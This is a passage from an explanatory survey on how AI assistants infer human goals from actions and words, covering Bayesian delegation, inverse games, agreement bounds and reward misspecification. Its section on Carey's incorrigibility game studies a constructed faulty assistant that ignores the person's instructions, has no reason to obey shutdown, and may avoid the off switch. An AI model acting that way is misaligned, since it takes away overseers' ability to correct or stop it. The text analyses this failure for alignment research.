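When Wang and colleagues paired different types of cook, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and the version with a uniform prior averaged 48.8, a difference smaller than the standard error. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs also matched the judgements of 45 people who watched the cooks more closely than those of the other four methods did. However, a cook using Bayesian Delegation can't tell when it has finished its own share of a joint subtask, so it can't move on early. Wang and colleagues expect larger teams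 to need norms and conventions as well.

### Combining words and actions

People in a real kitchen can also say what they want, though they often leave things out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* treats an instruction as one more observation. Its method, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan π for both players, carries out their own part of it and may mention some of the assistant's. The belief about the goal g and the plan is then

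P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(aᴴ | s, π) P(u | s, π),

where aᴴ is the person's action and u is what they say, if anything. To calculate the last factor, the program picks out the important steps in the plan and considers which of them the person might mention. A language model then estimates how likely someone who meant those steps would be to use those words.

Suppose a step to the left favours the kettle over the fridge by 4 to 1. The person then says "Could you pass me a cup?", which they would say three times as often when heading for the kettle as when heading for the fridge. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 12 to 1 for the kettle. Actions can also supply details that the words leave out. In one household problem, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant infers that it should bring three of each.

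The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If an assistant counted its own inaction as evidence, it might conclude that the person's goal requires no help and continue to do nothing. Bayesian Delegation does count a cook's own actions, which keeps the cooks' beliefs alike but carries a similar risk.

In 30 problems from the game of doors, keys and gems, each method had to infer which of four gems the person wanted.

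| Method | Average probability given to the true gem |
|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 |
| Human participants | 0.67 |
| Words only | 0.55 |
| Actions only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |

A random guess would score 0.25, and no method could score 1 because some problems didn't contain enough information to distinguish the gems. In 25 household problems, CLIPS scored 0.63, compared with 0.37 using words alone and 0.25 using actions alone. Inferring the goal also improved the help. In the gem game, CLIPS chose 97% of the keys and doors that the best plan required, while assistants that used a language model to follow the literal instruction chose about half.

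GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, was given the rules and a picture of the final moment. Its poor result does not show how well current models would do. CLIPS also had a short list of possible goals, and its designers wrote the test problems. CLIPS could not ask for clarification when an instruction was unclear, a limitation that REVOIR addressed in 2026.

### Actions that depend on beliefs

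So far, the actor's beliefs about the world have been the same as the observer's. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption in a version of the gem game with keys hidden in boxes. The player knows what is in each box, but the observer doesn't. If the player needs a blue key and walks past the first box, the observer can infer that the player believes there is no blue key in it.

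Each candidate is now a pair of a goal and a belief, so four goals and ten possible arrangements of keys make 40 candidates. The model's inferences correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements about goals and at 0.92 with their judgements about beliefs. For a simpler model, which assumed that players always move closer to their gem, the correlation for goals was only 0.17.

When several actors respond to one another, their behaviour depends partly on what each expects the others to do. Suppose a driver waits at a junction while another car approaches. A driver with plenty of time always waits, while one in a hurry waits only if she expects the other car to go first. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that she expects this, seeing her wait doubles the odds that she has plenty of time. But if the observer knows that she expects the other car to go first, her waiting is no evidence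 of whether she is in a hurry.

Her expectations depend on what she thinks the other driver wants and expects, and so on. Game theorists usually end this regress by assuming a *Nash equilibrium*, in which every agent's plan is the best it can do given the others' plans. An *inverse game* is the problem of finding objectives under which the observed behaviour would be such an equilibrium.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, apply this to a robot car that meets an oncoming driver who may go straight or turn left across its path. The usual method, maximum likelihood, keeps only the best-fitting objective. Before the driver starts to turn, that may well be going straight, in which case the robot drives on. Suppose driving on saves the robot two seconds if the other car goes straight, but sets it back the equivalent of a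 minute if the car turns. A robot that gives turning a 10% probability expects to gain 1.8 seconds and lose 6 by driving on, so it slows down.

Keeping a full belief over objectives normally means solving the game again for many of them, which is too slow on the road. Jain and colleagues train a neural network in advance on recorded interactions, with a game solver built into the training. The trained network can then generate plausible objectives in real time without solving any games. It also accepts camera images, so a turn signal can count as evidence before the car has moved far. In their driving simulations, the robot made safer decisions than with maximum likelihood and was no less efficient. The method assumes that the drivers are in equilibrium, so if a driver brakes because she has misjudged the other car, the observer may infer the wrong objective.

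### Rangers and poachers

An agent's response to one opponent may not reveal how it would respond to another. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a *leader* commits to a policy and a *follower* responds to it. Rangers, for instance, choose how often to patrol a reserve, and poachers decide whether to enter. If the leader's policy is μ, a Boltzmann-rational follower chooses action b with probability

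ν(b) ∝ exp(η Σ μ(a) r(a, b)),

where the sum runs over the leader's actions a, r is the follower's reward, and η plays the part of β. Watching the follower therefore reveals only how good each of its actions is *on average* against the current policy.

Suppose the rangers patrol on half of all days, picked at random, and staying away is worth 0 to the poacher. One candidate poacher gains 2 by entering on a day without a patrol and loses 2 by entering on a day with one. A second candidate gains or loses 10. Entering is worth 0 on average to both, so both enter on half the days, and the rangers can't tell them apart however long they watch. With η = 1, patrolling on 60% of days would reduce entries to 40% of days for the first poacher and 12% for the second, so the rangers need to know which one they face to decide whether extra patrols are worthwhile.

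Starting with a different fixed patrol doesn't solve the problem. At a patrol level of 60%, the first poacher averages −0.4, and so does a poacher who gains 5 and loses 4. The gain and the loss are both unknown, and each patrol level supplies only one equation, so the rangers can work out both if they observe the poacher at two levels.

The leader needs only an estimate of the follower's reward that leads it to choose a good policy, even if the estimate is inexact. Bergerault and colleagues call this weaker requirement *strategic identifiability* and prove that it can be impossible to meet. In some games, if the leader keeps to a single policy while learning, no method can guarantee with probability above ½ that its eventual shortfall will be below a certain fixed amount, whichever policy it uses and however many responses it sees.

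The remedy is for the leader to vary its policy. When the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the paper's algorithm chooses the policies whose responses should be most informative. After K rounds, the leader's shortfall is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. In some games no method can do better than order √(d/K), so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds in the worst case. Varying the policy also helped in simulated anti-poaching tests. But the guarantee assumes that the poacher responds to each patrol without considering later ones. A poacher who knew that the rangers were learning might stay away now to get lighter patrols later.

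### What it takes to agree

Agents that can exchange messages don't have to learn everything by watching. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence.

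Suppose two helpers start out thinking a person is equally likely to be heading for the kettle or the fridge. One sees the person take two steps to the left and gives the kettle a probability of 94%. The other sees only a later step to the right and gives it 20%. When they share these probabilities, each can work out that the first helper's evidence gives the kettle odds of 16 to 1 and the second's gives it odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 1, so both now give the kettle a probability of 80%. One message each was enough because they knew that they had seen different steps. If they might have seen the same step, they wouldn't know whether they were counting it twice, and they might need more messages.

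In 2005 Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages agreement takes, a question Aumann's theorem leaves open. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) recounts his result: two agents with a common prior can bring their estimates to within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order 1/(δε²), regardless of how many possible states of the world there are. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,000 messages, up to a constant factor.

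The reason is that while the agents disagree by more than ε, further messages will shift some agent's estimate by about ε. A rational agent can't predict which way its own estimate will move next, so the estimate follows a random walk. Since it must stay between 0 and 1, it can take only about 1/ε² steps of size ε. The extra factor of 1/δ appears because the agents might disagree in only some states.

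### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi extended this analysis to groups that have several objectives and don't share a prior. The current version of the work is *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). It uses these quantities:

- **M** is the number of objectives. Each belongs to a task and gives every state of that task a score between 0 and 1.
- **N** is now the number of agents, which may be people or AI systems, and not the number of candidates.
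- **D** is the number of states in a task.
- **ε** is the largest acceptable gap between two agents' expected scores.
- **δ** is the acceptable probability of a larger gap.
- **ν** measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If one helper starts at 90% for the kettle and another at 50%, the probabilities differ by 0.4 for each goal, so ν = 0.8.

The agents agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The state can include what a person wants. For example, if an objective scores 1 when the person wants the kettle and 0 otherwise, its expected score is the probability that the person wants the kettle.

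Nayebi's procedure takes the objectives one at a time. The agents exchange messages until their beliefs could all have come from one common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's method. The total number of messages is at most of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Nayebi also proves that in some cases every method needs at least on the order of MN² log (1/ε) bits. The N² reflects the number of pairs of agents. A stronger lower bound, MN²(Dν + log (1/ε)), also depends on D, but it covers only methods in which the agents first settle on a common prior, as in Nayebi's procedure, and no single bit of a message can change anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor.

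The table shows how much each quantity grows when one of the numbers doubles.

| What doubles | Lower bound, any method | Lower bound, narrower class (large Dν) | Upper bound, first term | Upper bound, second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives, M | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Agents, N | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times | 128 times |
| States, D | no change | about 2 times | 2 times | no change |

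With three agents, five objectives, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the upper bound is the larger one until a task has about 243 million states. A task whose states are described by 28 yes-or-no facts can exceed that number, and each additional fact after that roughly doubles the bound.

Nayebi concludes that trying to encode "all human values" is intractable, and in a talk in June 2026 advised choosing small sets of objectives instead. The general lower bound supports this conclusion only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents, ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the bound is 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. With a million agents, it would be 830 gigabytes for each objective. It also becomes impractically large if every state of a very large task has its own objective.

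The lower bounds are also worst cases, built from specially chosen objectives and priors, so ordinary tasks may be much easier. The two helpers in the kitchen needed one message each. The cooks in Bayesian Delegation shared a prior and watched the same movements, so they could coordinate without messages. Task structure can help too. If a task involves 40 yes-or-no facts but the objective depends on only five of them, agents who know which five can work with 32 states instead of 1.1 trillion.

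When agents have limited computing power and exchange noisy messages, Nayebi's guarantees allow the time needed to reach agreement to grow exponentially with the number of states, agents and objectives. These agents also have to rely on samples, which tend to miss rare disasters. If a disastrous state comes up once in a million cases, 10,000 random samples will miss it 99% of the time. Nayebi therefore recommends deliberately checking the most dangerous situations rather than covering all situations evenly.

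### Agreement without the truth

None of these bounds measures how long it takes to find out what a person wants. If two helpers both start out 99% sure that the person wants the fridge, they agree before exchanging any messages, even if they are wrong.

Agents with an accurate prior can also agree without learning the answer. Suppose a person wants tea when two lamps are both on or both off, and coffee when only one is on. Each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other, and each of two helpers sees only one lamp, a different one for each. Both helpers give tea a probability of ½, and telling each other so reveals nothing about the lamps. Since they already agree, an agreement procedure would stop there. If each helper also said whether their own lamp was on, both would know what the person wanted.

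## What happens when the true objective is not a candidate or the behaviour model is wrong?

A helper that starts with a uniform prior can still become certain of a wrong goal if the right one is missing from its list or if the person doesn't act as the helper assumes. Watching for longer then makes it more confident without making it more accurate.

### The closest candidate wins

Suppose the person in the kitchen is looking for their glasses and wants neither the kettle nor the fridge. Their search takes them left 60% of the time. The helper still believes that they want either the kettle or the fridge and step towards it 80% of the time. After 50 steps, the person has typically taken 30 steps to the left and 20 to the right, a lead of ten. The helper's odds for the kettle are then 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. After 100 steps, they are typically about a trillion to one.

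The KL divergence from the person's real behaviour is 0.105 nats per step for the kettle and 0.382 for the fridge, so evidence for the kettle over the fridge builds up at an average of 0.277 nats per step. Berk proved in 1966 that, under mild conditions, the belief settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the actual behaviour in KL divergence.

The closest candidate may be a useful approximation. If the glasses are next to the kettle, clearing the way to the kettle helps. But the divergence compares predictions of behaviour, so the closest candidate can be a goal the person does not care about at all.

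If two candidates are equally close, the belief may never settle. After 100 steps, someone who steps left or right with equal probability has a 76% chance of having taken at least four more steps one way than the other. With that lead, the helper is more than 99% sure of one goal, and another few hundred steps may make it just as sure of the other.

Bayes' rule can't detect this, because it only compares the candidates with each other. The recorded steps do provide evidence of it, since someone who wanted the kettle would take 30 or fewer of 50 steps to the left in only about one walk in a thousand. The helper discards this evidence when it divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

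### A test for a missing objective

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this information to detect that an objective is missing. In its example, a person wants a robot arm to carry a cup close to the table, so they keep pushing the arm down. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes the distance to the table, so none explains the pushes well.

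Their robot treats β as unknown and uses Bayes' rule to update a joint belief over β and the objective. If some objective explains the person's input well, high values of β become more probable. If none does, the probability moves to low values of β for every objective, and the robot can give the input less weight.

Suppose the helper in the kitchen allows β to be either the usual ln 4 or 0, at which the person steps at random. It starts with a probability of ¼ for each combination of goal and β. After 30 steps to the left and 20 to the right, it gives β = 0 a probability of 99.3%, so it is almost certain that neither goal explains the walk. It gives the kettle a probability of 50.4%, close to the 50% it started with.

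The test is less clear if the helper also considers β = 0.41, at which the person steps the right way 60% of the time. The kettle's probability then rises to 78%, because the walk looks like that of a clumsy person who wants tea. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially when its candidate set is rich enough to explain almost any single input. They expect the robot would need many more inputs before no candidate could explain them all. Varied situations should help too. If somebody moves the kettle, a clumsy tea drinker will head for its new position, while someone looking for their glasses will not.

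They tried the method with demonstrations and physical corrections on a robot arm with seven joints, and call the results promising. All the tasks involved planning the arm's movements, and the candidate objectives had few features. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related risk for agents that can modify themselves. If such an agent drops a concept like consent because the concept doesn't improve its score, later corrections about consent will look like noise to it. The paper's classification is theoretical, and nobody has yet validated it on deployed systems.

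### Does the person want tea, or fail to avoid it?

Someone who wants the fridge but steps away from it 80% of the time walks exactly like someone who wants the kettle and steps towards it 80% of the time. The formula for Boltzmann-rational choice describes the first person if β = −ln 4. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't rule out the explanation that the person wants the fridge, even though most people would call it absurd.

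A *planner* is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner includes all their skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward. Here are five explanations for why someone always walks to the kettle.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly | Likes tea |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy anyway | Zero everywhere |
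| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Does the reverse of planning sensibly | Hates tea |

All five predict the same actions. If the observer allows every possible planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Watching the person in new environments removes much of the ambiguity when the behaviour model is correct, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity about the planner. If somebody moves the kettle, a tea hater who plans in reverse will follow it just as a tea lover would.

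When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward.

1. Any explanation produces the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
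2. The three middle explanations in the table take only a few lines more than the policy. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the tea hater is about as simple as the tea lover.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the policy, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of the effect in each case. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple theory despite a long search.

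If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity does harm. Suppose the prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, and the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one. The sensible explanation then starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable than the degenerate one. Observing more behaviour doesn't change that ratio, because both explanations predict the behaviour equally well.

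The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language needs only short programs to express the few operations they use. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three middle explanations, but not the one in which the agent hates tea.

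An assistant can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### Christiano's easy version

Paul Christiano poses the "easy goal inference problem" in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. An observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

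More data can't help, because the table already contains everything the person would do or say. Suppose someone eats cake every evening and says every morning that they want to stop. The table predicts both perfectly, but it doesn't show which is the mistake. A perfect predictor can imitate this person, but to serve them better than they serve themselves, the observer has to decide which parts of their behaviour to discard as mistakes. For this reason, Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that such a model would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

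### What the observer can add

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't supply them. The helper in the kitchen makes one such assumption when it requires β to be positive, which alone excludes the fridge lover who walks the wrong way. A list of plausible goals is another. A few such assumptions may make the remaining problem solvable with data, though nobody has shown which ones are enough for people in general.

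Evidence from inside the actor can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite objectives would explain why. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

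If Alice were a program, an observer could settle the question by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above ½, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below ½. But the observer would have to know what the variables stand for, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and using it requires assuming that she is honest and knows what she wants.

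The observer can also take on a narrower task. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A helper that only clears the person's path has to predict where they are going, but it doesn't need to know whether they would be better off without the coffee.

### Which errors can the observer afford?

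The results so far allow any planner. In practice, an observer picks one behaviour model and hopes that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in that model are harmless, given unlimited data and a candidate set that contains every reward function. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, while their looser one requires only that it have the same best policies.

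| Assumed behaviour | Errors that keep the full ranking | Errors that keep the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the actor takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus | No simple description |

If the observer assumes β = ln 4 and the person steps towards the kettle only 60% of the time, it will infer that the right step is worth 0.29 more than the wrong one, when the true difference is 1. It still correctly identifies which step is better. This is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model to perfect optimality, apart from its fit to human behaviour.

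None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had shown only that such errors change the answer, and had expected small errors to have small effects.

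The three-tile kitchen, with its door, table and kettle, shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is R plus a shaping term, but doesn't know the potential x at the table or the person's β. An observer that knows the true discount factor, ½, sees that it can't learn x. One that believes the discount factor is 0.49 finds that only x ≈ 0.5 fits the data, whatever x really is.

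Now suppose that x is 1,000 and the person's discount factor really does drop to 0.49. The best plan is then to walk back and forth between the table and the door forever, while the observer expects them to go to the kettle. This takes a very large x, since the person would still go to the kettle for any x between 0 and about 150. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding rewards like the one with x = 1,000 from the candidate set may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set.

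They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to a nearly opposite reward, for any model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward. Someone with β = ln 4 who values the kettle side only 0.01 more than the fridge side steps left 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% if the preference is reversed, so a bias of less than one percentage point reverses the inferred goal. This can matter even if the person hardly cares which side they reach, because the observer can't distinguish them from someone who cares a lot and walks almost at random. Only the product of β and the value difference affects behaviour.

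*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* generalises the 2022 results to wider classes of behaviour models.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also find a very bad worst case. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the assumed one. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, a demonstrator can differ arbitrarily little from the assumed model and still make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of the largest possible.

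This demonstrator is very contrived. In the example, the demonstrator chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the observer records one choice. If the demonstrator's objective lies in one extreme range, it is vastly more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny window around the recorded one. The record is then strong evidence for those objectives, but the observer doesn't know it. Real people are unlikely to have biases that happen to match the observer's data.

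Their positive result assumes that the real and assumed policies are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence in the states the actor visits,

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so improving the behaviour model is worthwhile. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, so it doesn't always hold.

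They tested this on grids where the actor could walk to a distant goal or stop at a nearer reward, with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. Some simulated actors underestimated the slipping and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the behaviour model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a craft on a pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position from a policy that imitated these players. As its behaviour model moved from near-perfect play towards the human policy, its estimate improved.

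Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have similar parameters and rank policies in opposite ways, that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the shaped rewards behind Skalse and Abate's bad cases were never candidates. The two sets of results are compatible, because inference can be fairly stable over a small, well-chosen family of rewards, but nothing ensures that stability when the observer allows every reward function.

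Even in small problems, a wrong behaviour model can impair inference more than the irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares an observer that knows the actor's kind of irrationality with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. In random environments and a driving task, the wrong assumption impaired inference far more than any difference between kinds of irrationality. Some kinds even improved inference for an observer that knew about them. In one grid, a short-sighted actor goes to a reward at the bottom because it can't see the one at the top. The Boltzmann observer wrongly concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

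### An assistant that sees no reason to stop

An assistant that is unsure of the objective has a reason to accept correction, because a person's instruction is evidence about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this for an assistant that a person can switch off. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the assistant can lose this reason if the candidate set is wrong.

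In his game, the person's objective depends on a parameter θ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error flips a sign, and the assistant mistakenly believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. Although it is uncertain about θ, it believes the risky action is worth at least 2 for either value, so nothing the person says can change its choice.

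The loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average. The remaining cases are worth at most 2 each, so the person loses on average whatever they do. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty assistant has no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to that instruction, the person can ask for the safe action and then for shutdown. A working assistant then yields 1 and a faulty one is switched off, which yields 0, so the average is 0.9.

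Even this fails if the faulty assistant can avoid situations where the person can switch it off. A large reward for shutting down makes a working assistant shut down too, so it does nothing useful. A reward that exactly makes up for what the assistant loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves the assistant slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the assistant slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the button's parts.

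These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But even rare errors matter, because people want a shutdown button for the cases in which the designers have made a mistake, and a guarantee that assumes no mistakes doesn't cover the cases where they most need it. In Lazarski and Fisac's block game, a literal robot also builds the wrong shape whatever the person does, but the true goal is on its list and clearer signalling solves the problem. Carey's faulty assistant would misread even a clear signal. A test for poor fit like Bobu and colleagues' might catch some errors, but Carey warns that a system that handles only some kinds of error remains uncorrectable for the others.

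### Do people have a reward function at all?

All of this assumes that the person has some reward function, even if the observer can't find it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, denies this. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. For any two outcomes, a reward function either ranks one higher or makes them equal. If Berlin is right, there are some pairs where neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good.

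Suppose someone can't choose between a flat near their friends and a flat near their ageing parents. If they valued the two equally, a slightly lower rent for one would make them choose it. If they still can't choose after the rent is lowered, no pair of numbers describes their preferences. An observer of their choices would probably infer a small difference in value and a lot of noise, so this is another case where a missing candidate is mistaken for noisy choice.

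Spizzirri argues that an assistance game can't represent this possibility, because the assistant is uncertain only about *which* reward function the person has. He also argues that records of what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose, and that a fixed description of people's values will go out of date as an AI system changes the world and what those values mean in it. He thinks each known remedy for one of these three problems runs into another of them.

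Defenders can point to narrow tasks, such as walking through a kitchen, where a reward function usually describes well what a person wants, even if mercy and liberty have no common measure. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and directs his argument at more autonomous systems.

They can also replace the single reward with several, one for each value, and leave some outcomes unranked. Spizzirri replies that the assistant still has to pick one action, and that any rule for picking brings back a ranking or makes the choice arbitrary. This is a fair point when the values conflict. But many actions are good under every reward, as boiling the water was for tea, coffee and soup, and when the rewards conflict the assistant can leave the choice to the person. Spizzirri objects that asking about every decision doesn't scale, but this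 is less of a problem if conflicts are rare.

If people's values change, the observer can keep updating. Spizzirri calls this the right direction, but objects that current methods replace one fixed target with a newer one and pursue it until the next update. He proposes a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. He also says his argument doesn't prove that every fixed specification must fail. The argument depends on Berlin's view of values, which philosophers dispute, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners holds even for a person with a perfectly consistent reward function.
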